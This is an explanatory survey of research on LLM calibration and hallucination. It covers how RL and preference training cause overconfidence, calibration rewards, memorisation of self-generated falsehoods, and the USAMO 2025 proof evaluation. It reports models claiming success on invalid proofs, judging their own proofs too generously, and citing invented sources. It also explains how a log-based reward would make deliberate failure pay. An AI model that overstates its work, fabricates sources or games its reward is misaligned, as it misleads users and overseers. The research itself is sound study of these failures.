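Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, as pretraining does, so the theory allows it to preserve calibration. Reinforcement learning and preference training have other objectives. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance, and the model gives A with probability q. If a right answer earns 1 point, the average reward is

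0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q = 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when q = 0.6. A model trained only to be right should give answer A every time, so the frequency of its answers doesn't reflect the 40% chance that A is wrong. Adding a confidence term to the reward can change this. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) describes the same shift towards one answer over many updates, in which responses with even a slight advantage keep gaining probability until the model is almost certain of them.

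Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that then went through direct preference optimization. The last was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The six-model comparison can't separate the stages of post-training this way because it tested only the finished assistants. But the Mistral comparison covers a single family of models, and its result seems to conflict with a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, that study found that instruction tuning and synthetic data were the main causes of miscalibration. The theory could still be consistent with this finding, since it predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data.

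Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite two more specific explanations. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are right, which teaches the language model to be overconfident. This could easily inflate the percentages that a model states. The explanation is less convincing for the probability that a model assigns to a bare letter such as "B", because a letter has no confident or hesitant wording. Mistral was also trained with direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model, so the explanation applies to it only if the preference data had the same bias.

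Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to preference collapse, in which preference training leads the model to concentrate its probability on one answer and neglect others that might be right. This explanation fits the letter probabilities and the Mistral result better. It also fits Xie and colleagues' finding that the confidence of open models from several families tended to be close to either 0 or 1.

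Concentrated probability can't explain all of the miscalibration, though. In the ownership experiment, confidence changed with the layout of the conversation even though the weights and the proposed answer were the same in both versions. Post-training seems to cause at least two separate problems, and correcting one may not fix the other.

### When tuned models still give useful confidence

Some evidence is more favourable to tuned models. Tian and colleagues (2023), also cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. In the six-model study, stated percentages were worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 60.8 points, compared with 28.8 for P(True). However, that study asks about three wrong options for every right one, which especially penalises a model that habitually states high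 percentages. Neither result shows which measure is better in general, so developers have to compare them on the questions that matter for their product.

A tuned model can also keep its ability to rank answers after it loses calibration. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) states this finding in its title. Xie and colleagues report that five newer open models had average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81 across seven tasks, while their average ECEs ranged from 11 to 26 points.

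How researchers read the probabilities makes a difference here. Xie and colleagues ask the model whether its answer is correct and compute

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The division removes the probability that the model gives to other words. For tasks with fixed answers, the divisor is the total probability of the allowed answers. Dividing this way raised Gemma 3 4B's average AUROC from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.75, but made almost no difference for GLM-4 9B. Information that seems lost may therefore still be in the model's output.

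Fine-tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, including two sizes of LLaVA, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. LLaVA is fine-tuned to imitate example answers, without a reward, so this result is compatible with the cross-entropy theory.

### Repairing confidence after post-training

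Adjusting the temperature T is the easiest repair, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and some questions with known answers to choose T. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a method by Luo and colleagues (2025) that uses the base model's calibrated confidence to adjust the tuned model's, without needing known answers. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses the base model, and leaves the tuned model's weights unchanged. The paper warns that better calibration may lead people to trust answers that are still wrong.

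Xie and colleagues instead added another round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. They trained the released version of Qwen3 4B on the seven test tasks, along with questions about whether its answers were correct. For maths and trivia, they used self-distillation, in which the model wrote its own solutions and the researchers kept the correct ones as training examples. Training on the original solutions to the grade-school maths problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

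They also trained the released model on the same data in two other ways, with GRPO (the reinforcement learning method used for DeepSeek-R1) and with direct preference optimization.

| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 16.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 3.4 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 13.5 |
| After direct preference optimization | 81.3% | 0.785 | 11.7 |

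Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the calibration error and also improved the ranking. The other two methods both lowered the ECE slightly, and only direct preference optimization reduced AUROC, although the paper's abstract says that both methods made confidence less reliable. The researchers attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. The released model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is much better evidence that supervised fine-tuning repairs calibration than that reinforcement learning destroys it. Training and testing used the same seven tasks, so the results don't show whether the repair carries over to other kinds of question.

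The repair makes a confidence threshold easier to use. In a test on trivia questions, a system looked up a document whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a confidence between those values. With the repaired model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

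The repaired model was only slightly better than the released one at choosing which questions to look up. When each looked up about a fifth of the questions, accuracy rose by 8.3 points with the repaired model and 7.9 with the released one. Most of the practical benefit came from being able to choose how often to search.

### Whether calibration lasts as a model learns

Developers keep updating their models, and a correction fitted to one version may not work for the next. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, from three open models: Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B.

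Outdated confidence estimates can score well on an ordinary test because the same questions are often easy or hard at every checkpoint. Models tend to learn common facts early and keep them, and they may never learn obscure ones. Wang and colleagues therefore built contrast sets of questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another gets wrong. A method does well on these only if its confidence changes with the model's knowledge. The table gives AUROC for Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA.

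| Source of confidence | All questions | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Scores copied from an earlier checkpoint | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the model's own answer | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Confidence training on earlier checkpoints | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Confidence training on the tested checkpoints | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The copied scores contain no information about the later model, yet their AUROC on the full set is 0.83. On the contrast set they do no better than chance. The other methods perform almost equally on the full set but differ clearly on the contrast set, so a developer who looked only at the full set would miss most of the difference.

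Confidence training carries over to later versions of a model to some extent. Wang and colleagues trained a small add-on to state the model's confidence, using a checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B from 10% of the way through pretraining. On the finished model, this add-on had an AUROC of 0.87, close to the 0.89 of one trained on the finished model. The add-on trained on the finished model scored only 0.67 on the early checkpoint. Wang and colleagues suggest that features a model develops early tend to persist, while those it develops later are missing from earlier versions.

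Training on several checkpoints at once also helped, probably because it favours signals that work in more than one version of the model. For Marin 8B, it raised AUROC on the contrast set from 0.64 to 0.81. Using a separate model to judge the answers is less reliable. A judge based on Qwen3 8B matched the best method on Olmo 3 7B but did worse on the other two models, where it was less likely to answer the contrast questions correctly itself.

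These checkpoints all come from pretraining, so the study doesn't test whether a repair like that of Xie and colleagues would still work after an assistant is updated. Developers could use the study's method to find out, by comparing the assistant before and after the update on questions where one version is right and the other is wrong.

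## Reinforcement learning on trivia questions: how models learn their own errors

Reinforcement learning can change which facts a model recalls and how confident it is. When an attempt earns an outcome reward for a right answer, training makes the whole attempt more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a trivia question whose answer is Mount Everest. The model's reasoning places the mountain in Arizona and gives its height as 3,000 metres, then retracts both claims and reaches the right answer. Models often solve mathematics problems by trying ideas and abandoning them, but a trivia question leaves little to work out, so the same habit mostly adds false claims, which training then reinforces.

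### Collecting false claims from right answers

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Training made one pass through about 3,600 questions from each of two datasets, with eight attempts per question.

- **QuALITY** contains multiple-choice questions about 265 books and articles. The base models first had extra pretraining on these texts and then learned to imitate worked answers. During reinforcement learning they saw only the title and author, so they had to answer from memory.
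- **TriviaQA** contains general trivia questions. Here the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the released, post-trained models.

For each question, the researchers randomly picked one attempt with the right answer. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, looked for a false claim in the attempt's reasoning, checking it against the original story for QuALITY and against web pages for TriviaQA. It then turned the claim into a multiple-choice question, such as "Where is Mount Everest located?", with the false claim as one option and three invented alternatives. This produced 552 to 2,435 questions for each model and dataset.

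The researchers saved eight checkpoints during training and gave every checkpoint these questions. Recall is 1 if the model picks the falsehood and 0 otherwise. The memorization score is

m = average recall at all checkpoints after the model produced the claim − recall at the last checkpoint before

Suppose a model produces a false claim between checkpoints 3 and 4. If it doesn't pick the claim at checkpoint 3 but picks it at four of the five later checkpoints, the score is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. If it had already picked the claim at checkpoint 3, the score would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Because the score averages over the later checkpoints, a false claim adds little to it if the model soon stops picking that claim.

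Recall could also rise simply because training makes a model more decisive. To control for this, the researchers collected false claims in the same way from 1,000 questions that the models never trained on. The table averages the results over the six models.

| | Recall before | Recall after | Memorization score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, rewarded claims | 73.5% | 79.2% | 5.66 |
| QuALITY, control claims | 79.8% | 80.2% | 0.47 |
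| TriviaQA, rewarded claims | 40.4% | 44.4% | 4.01 |
| TriviaQA, control claims | 42.1% | 42.0% | −0.13 |

Across both datasets, recall rose by 4.83 points for rewarded falsehoods and 0.17 points for the controls. The rise was larger for rewarded falsehoods in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. On QuALITY, the controls started about six points higher than the rewarded falsehoods, so they had less room to rise, but on TriviaQA the two groups started close together and recall rose only for the rewarded falsehoods.

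The effect is modest, about one extra falsehood in every 25 on TriviaQA. Recall was well above the 25% expected from guessing even before the reward, so training mostly strengthened errors the models were already inclined to make.

The reasoning behind right answers contained many errors that training could strengthen. In a sample of attempts with right answers, between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false claim, depending on the model and dataset. The rate was highest on QuALITY, where a model can reach the right option by luck.

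### Evidence that the reward matters

Atmakuru and Goyal also tracked false claims from attempts that ended in a wrong answer, which training makes less likely. Their average memorization score was about −0.2 points on QuALITY and −2.0 on TriviaQA, so writing a falsehood doesn't seem to be enough to make a model memorize it. The comparison is imperfect because a false claim in a failed attempt may be the wrong answer itself, whereas one in a successful attempt is usually a side remark.

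The multiple-choice format raises another doubt, because the options in the inspected questions usually omitted the true answer. On QuALITY, it was missing from all 200 inspected questions, so a model could only choose between falsehoods. On TriviaQA, it appeared in 39 of 200. During training, the number of these 39 questions on which the model picked the true answer fell from 27 to 15, while the number on which it picked its own false answer rose from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but it suggests that training can stop a model from choosing a true answer it would otherwise have recognised.

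A model that picks a falsehood from a list may not write it unprompted, so the researchers also measured the probability that the model would write the false claim in response to the original question. This probability rose sharply after the rewarded update and stayed higher, with no comparable rise for the controls. It is unknown how often users would see these particular falsehoods.

On TriviaQA, the researchers compared claims that a model retracted later in its reasoning with claims that it left standing. The average scores were about 3.8 and 3.9 points, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. GPT-4.1-mini labelled which claims were retracted, and a hand check found that 87% of its "retracted" labels and 91% of its other labels were correct. Errors at that rate would shrink a real difference by only about a fifth, so they can't explain the absence of a large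 one.

Another test measured abstention by replacing one of the invented options with "None of the above". After a model earned a reward for an attempt containing the falsehood, the rate at which it chose this option fell by an average of 7.23 points. For the controls, the average change was only 0.07 points, although individual models moved by up to five points in either direction.

The models also retained the falsehoods, generally recalling them about as often after a second pass through the training questions as they had just after the reward.

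### How GRPO rewards a lucky attempt

The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the advantage formula given earlier for DeepSeek-R1. If a share p of the attempts is right, and rewards are 1 or 0, the average is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The advantage of a right attempt is therefore

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
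|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

When two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets three times the advantage it would get if six were right. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training strongly reinforces a false claim that appears in a rare right attempt.

Memorization scores were generally higher for questions with fewer right attempts. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that the size of the advantage may explain this, but they don't isolate its effect. Hard questions often concern obscure subjects, so a model may also know less that contradicts a falsehood. A direct test would change the size of the advantage while keeping the questions the same.

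The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a false claim that appears in all eight attempts should get little net reinforcement, because the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. A claim is reinforced most when it appears in the right attempts and is missing from the wrong ones, which can easily happen by chance when only one or two attempts are right.

The researchers repeated the experiment with PPO, an older method that estimates advantages without comparing attempts in a group, and the average score was almost the same. They also tried a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its starting point. With the penalty set to 0.001, a common but small value, the average score on QuALITY fell only from 5.66 to 5.14. A stronger penalty might lower the score further, but it would also limit what the model learns from the reward.

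After one pass of training, the models' accuracy rose by about 7 points on unseen QuALITY questions and 1.7 points on TriviaQA ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the falsehoods.

The main uncertainty is how far these results apply to commercial models, which may be much larger and trained for longer on a mixture of tasks. The experiment also relies heavily on GPT-4.1-mini to find the false claims and write questions about them, though 98% of 200 TriviaQA claims it labelled false really were false.

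### Fine-tuning on true but unfamiliar facts

Training on true statements can also cause hallucinations. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied supervised fine-tuning, where the example answers often contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining.

The researchers first tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different proportions of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

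The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it got worse at the test questions. A simple formula explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 ≈ 40.6% when the model answers all the known questions and none of the unknown ones. If training continues until it answers the unknown ones as well, the predicted accuracy falls to about 36.4%.

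An extreme case shows that the model was losing access to facts it had known. When the researchers trained one version only on unknown facts and stopped early, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions about the facts it had known best. When they let it learn the whole training set, that figure fell to 55.8%.

Training did little harm when it stopped after five to ten passes through the data, because accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked then and the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts. Removing the unknown facts from the training set also avoided the damage. It is still worth keeping facts that the model knows less well. Training on facts it got right only some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for the facts it knew best.

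In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated why learning new facts in fine-tuning makes models less accurate on facts they already know. They first reproduced the effect in newer open models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

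Fine-tuning may teach a model to answer whether or not it knows, or the model may run out of capacity to store facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested both explanations by training models on invented facts about realistic names and arbitrary codes. Learning that a city called "Bergadena" is in Greece led the model to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about "Loc_fcfb42" did not, and even a million facts about such codes caused almost no forgetting. Both explanations predict that the codes would cause forgetting too, so the results suggest instead that names interfere with each other when the model represents them in similar ways.

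Their remedy, self-distillation, differs from the method of the same name that Xie and colleagues used to repair calibration. The researchers save a copy of the model after brief training on known facts, then penalize the model whenever its probabilities move away from the copy's. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. If the new facts aren't needed, developers can instead update only the model's attention layers. When the researchers tested this, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

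A developer can filter a fixed set of examples before fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its training text as it goes, so any check has to run during training. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that checking every sentence takes a lot of compute, and that penalising claims the model later retracts might suppress the exploration that helps with mathematics.

### Hallucination rates in OpenAI's reasoning models

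Concern about hallucination in reasoning models grew in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* included results on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about people. Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced them on his blog:

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (the earlier model) | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

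The o3 model gave more right answers than o1 but also hallucinated twice as often. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. Attempting more questions would then explain only part of the increase, because the share of attempted answers that were wrong would still have risen from 25% to 36%. Willison doubted that the result deserved its headlines, since OpenAI had shared few details of the test. We also can't tell from these figures whether reinforcement learning caused the change, because the models differ in other ways.

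Later reports use different measures. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives results on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The share of incorrect claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. Both rates rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 before falling in GPT-5.2. These figures are not comparable with the 33% on PersonQA, because PersonQA tests facts chosen to provoke errors, while the newer test counts every claim in ordinary conversations.

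In May 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default ChatGPT model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. This figure comes from internal tests, according to Signal and Syntax (2026), a site that covers AI tools. The independent AA-Omniscience results described earlier are more mixed, with hallucination rates still differing widely between leading models.

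### RLCR: a reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to take confidence into account. Their method is called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, discusses its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the squared error that the Brier score averages. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1.

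If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The best choice is therefore q = p, which earns p². For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.00 |
| 100% | −0.40 |

Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This would not always hold if the reward used the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome instead of the squared error. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would then earn an average of 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.31. An answer the model knew was wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0, so the model would do better by failing on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains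 that the squared error avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

RLCR doesn't reward abstention. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, it can earn at most 0, while any answer with some chance of being right, even a randomly guessed birthday, earns slightly more on average when its confidence is accurate. A developer who wants the system to abstain must add a rule, such as hiding answers below 75% confidence. The effect is similar to that of the penalties Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, but the developer can choose the threshold after training.

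Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, using 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question, including both, one or neither of the two it needed, so the text did not always support a confident answer. They compared RLCR with ordinary outcome rewards and with a second model trained to judge the answers.

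| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Outcome reward, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lost only about one point of accuracy. But its confidence is less informative than its ECE of 0.03 suggests. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, only a little worse than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69, although the model trained on outcome rewards alone does no better than chance, at 0.50.

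An ECE of 0.21 on the other tests, which cover subjects such as trivia, science and mathematics, is still high. The researchers acknowledge this and add that the model sometimes gives high confidence to several contradictory answers. A 75% threshold chosen on one kind of question might therefore let through many more errors on another.

Most of the gain came from the reward, not from prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty. The longer prompt lowered the ordinary model's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the discussion raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and more than halved the length of its output.

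Training on mathematics problems with RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, and the separate judge did equally well. Fine-tuning on 500 worked examples before RLCR lowered the ECE further, to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without this step. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

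*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and aims to improve calibration without giving up much accuracy. RLCR's reward, though, doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is true, so a model that reaches the right answer through a false claim about Mount Everest can still earn the full reward.

### Calibration-Aware Generation: exploring before committing

Long answers need a finer-grained approach, because a biography may contain twenty true claims and five false ones. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents Calibration-Aware Generation, which lets the model reason as freely as before but trains it to mark each step as reliable or unreliable and to build its answer from the reliable ones.

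1. **Collect reasoning.** The model answers about 5,000 general questions, writing out its reasoning first.
2. **Label each step.** An automatic checker called VeriScore splits each step into separate claims and searches the web for support. A step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims is above a threshold.
3. **Revise the answer.** GPT-5 removes or softens whatever came from unreliable steps, without adding anything new.
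4. **Fine-tune.** The model learns to reproduce the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer. After training, it writes the labels itself and needs no search.

Smaller models go through a further training stage. The small model writes its own labelled reasoning and answers, and training moves the probability it assigns to each token towards the probability assigned by a larger model that has already learned the method.

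In a sample of 1,000 answers, the revision in step 3 raised the average factuality score from 68% to 80%. GPT-5 classified 96% of the revised answers as containing nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer.

The main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and helpfulness, so it is low if either is low. Accuracy is the share of claims that the checker can support. Helpfulness is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if 20 supported claims are expected, an answer with 20 claims, 14 of them supported, has an accuracy, helpfulness and score of 0.70. Removing five unsupported claims and one supported claim raises accuracy to 0.93 and lowers helpfulness to 0.65, for a score of 0.76.

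The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, on five tests of long answers.

| | Baseline | Trained to abstain | Reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward | Calibration-Aware Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 67.9 | 71.8 |

Abstention does badly because refusing a whole question discards true claims along with false ones. The new method improves every model by about five to ten points, and both of its parts are needed for this gain. For Qwen3 14B, labelling the steps without changing the answers raised the average from 67.5 to only 68.0, and training on revised answers without the labels raised it to 69.7.

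The three Qwen models' answers also became 56% to 63% shorter, which reduced response generation time by 21% to 37%. Some readers may want the omitted detail, but leaving it out lowers the helpfulness score only when the number of supported claims falls below the expected number.

VeriScore both labelled the training data and scored the final answers, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that VeriScore rates highly. The improvements on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, are some evidence that it also became more accurate, because those tests have fixed answers.

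Atmakuru and Goyal's results raise a different concern, that step 4 may lead the model to memorize its own false claims. This step trains the model to reproduce its original reasoning, including the false claims, with a label that marks them as unreliable. If models memorize claims they retract as strongly as claims they don't, the label may not prevent memorization either. Measuring recall of the labelled falsehoods before and after training would be one way to test this.

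The method can help a model withhold doubtful claims, but it can't supply missing facts. On biographies, it raised Qwen3 14B's score from 43.5 to 54.7. Giving the original model retrieved documents instead raised the score to 87.6, and combining the two raised it to 89.9.

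## The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad: right-looking proofs that do not hold

Outcome rewards can reinforce false claims in a model's reasoning. In mathematics, they also allow non-rigorous reasoning, meaning text that reads like a proof but has an invalid, missing or unjustified step. Readers easily miss such a step, partly because the conclusion is often true.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) looked for steps that look right but do not hold in models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students. Entrants qualify through easier contests such as the AIME, which ask only for a numerical answer. The USAMO has six problems worth seven points each, and full marks require a complete proof.

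### How people and models graded the proofs

The researchers ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, before solutions could have entered any training text. They told each model in the prompt that human judges would grade its proof and deduct marks for skipping important steps. Each of the eleven models attempted every problem four times, which gave 264 solutions.

The four judges had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them graded each solution independently and gave partial credit for real progress. The contest publishes no marking scheme, so the judges wrote their own from solutions on a mathematics forum, after checking those solutions.

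Petrov and colleagues then gave three of the models the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of grading, and had them grade the same proofs. The table shows total scores out of 42 for seven of the eleven models.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | o3-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
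| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 19.3 | 14.9 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

The best model got 30% of the points, and seven of the eleven got less than 5%. The top four earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. Three of those four were released after the contest, so their training data may have included solutions. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 2 points out of 42, although a related model, R1-Zero, had answered most AIME questions correctly.

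All three model judges overrated their own proofs. The most extreme was o3-mini, which gave itself 19.5 points where human judges gave it 0.9. But it gave almost the same score to every model in the table, so its main problem was failing to recognise invalid steps. The o4-mini model agreed better with the human judges, but across all eleven models it overrated OpenAI's by about 8.5 points on average and the others by about 2.8. Clear writing may account for part of that difference, since the human judges found OpenAI's solutions especially easy to read.

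Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always reported success. The few exceptions included two attempts at problem 2 in which o3 reported that it had no rigorous solution.

### A proof that works for one polynomial

Problem 2 concerns a polynomial P of degree n, with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every divisor of P of degree k with real coefficients has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a root that isn't a real number. Flash-Thinking, a Google model, argued as follows:

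1. Suppose that all the roots of P are real.
2. Let the roots be 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n.
3. Then (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k) is a divisor of P.
4. Its roots are all positive, so none of its coefficients is zero.
5. This contradicts the condition, so P must have a nonreal root.

The calculations are correct and the conclusion is true. The error is in step 2, where the model replaces an arbitrary polynomial with one it chose. With roots 1 and 2, the divisor x² − 3x + 2 has no zero coefficient, but with roots 1 and −1, the divisor is x² − 1, where the coefficient of x is zero, so step 4 fails.

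A valid proof has to show that a suitable divisor exists whatever the roots are. When k is 2, this takes only a few lines. For any three roots r, s and t, the coefficient of x is −(r + s) in (x − r)(x − s) and −(r + t) in (x − r)(x − t). These can't both be zero, because s and t are different. Neither constant term is zero, because P has a nonzero constant term, so at least one of the two divisors has no zero coefficient.

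For larger k, several coefficients could be zero, and replacing one root may only move the zero to another coefficient. An attempt by Claude 3.7 failed here because it considered only the case where the same coefficient is zero for both choices of root, then treated the whole problem as solved.

The judges classified the first error in each solution. Faulty logic, as in Claude's attempt, was the most common kind, and models also often called a crucial step "trivial" instead of proving it. The other three kinds were:

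- Unproven or false assumptions. In the geometry problem, o3-mini took it for granted that a point lay outside a circle, which was wrong.
- A hopeless strategy. Most models set out to prove that Bob wins the game in problem 3, but Alice can always win.
- Mistakes in algebra or arithmetic. The original DeepSeek-R1 got 1,894,391 for a sum that equals 3,395,016, and so rejected a case that works.

### What a reward for the final answer misses

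Problem 5 shows how far a correct answer can be from a proof. It asks for every positive integer k that makes

(1/(n + 1)) × Σᵢ C(n, i)ᵏ

a whole number for all positive integers n. Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n, and i runs from 0 to n. For n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. That rules out every odd k. A model could try a few more values of n, guess that every even k works, and be right. The hard part is to prove it for all n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 of the seven points on this problem.

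An outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, would give a correct guess the same score as a proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a DeepSeek model built to write proofs, adds that many theorems have no final answer to reward.

Petrov and colleagues saw apparent side effects of such training. QwQ, an open model, found that all even numbers satisfy problem 5, but gave 2 as its final answer because it treated the problem as requiring a single number in a box. Reinforcement learning often uses such boxes so that a program can find the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes filled a gap in a proof with an invented source. All four of its attempts at problem 6 cited works that the judges couldn't find, including one with an emoji in its title.

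The test compares finished models, so it can't show how much of the weakness comes from outcome rewards. Models soon did far better, so the weakness wasn't permanent.

### Later results, and who graded them

In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the company ran the test itself, and three former IMO medallists graded the proofs. The model gave no answer to the sixth problem. In an interview with Scientific American, two members of the OpenAI team presented this as progress on hallucination.

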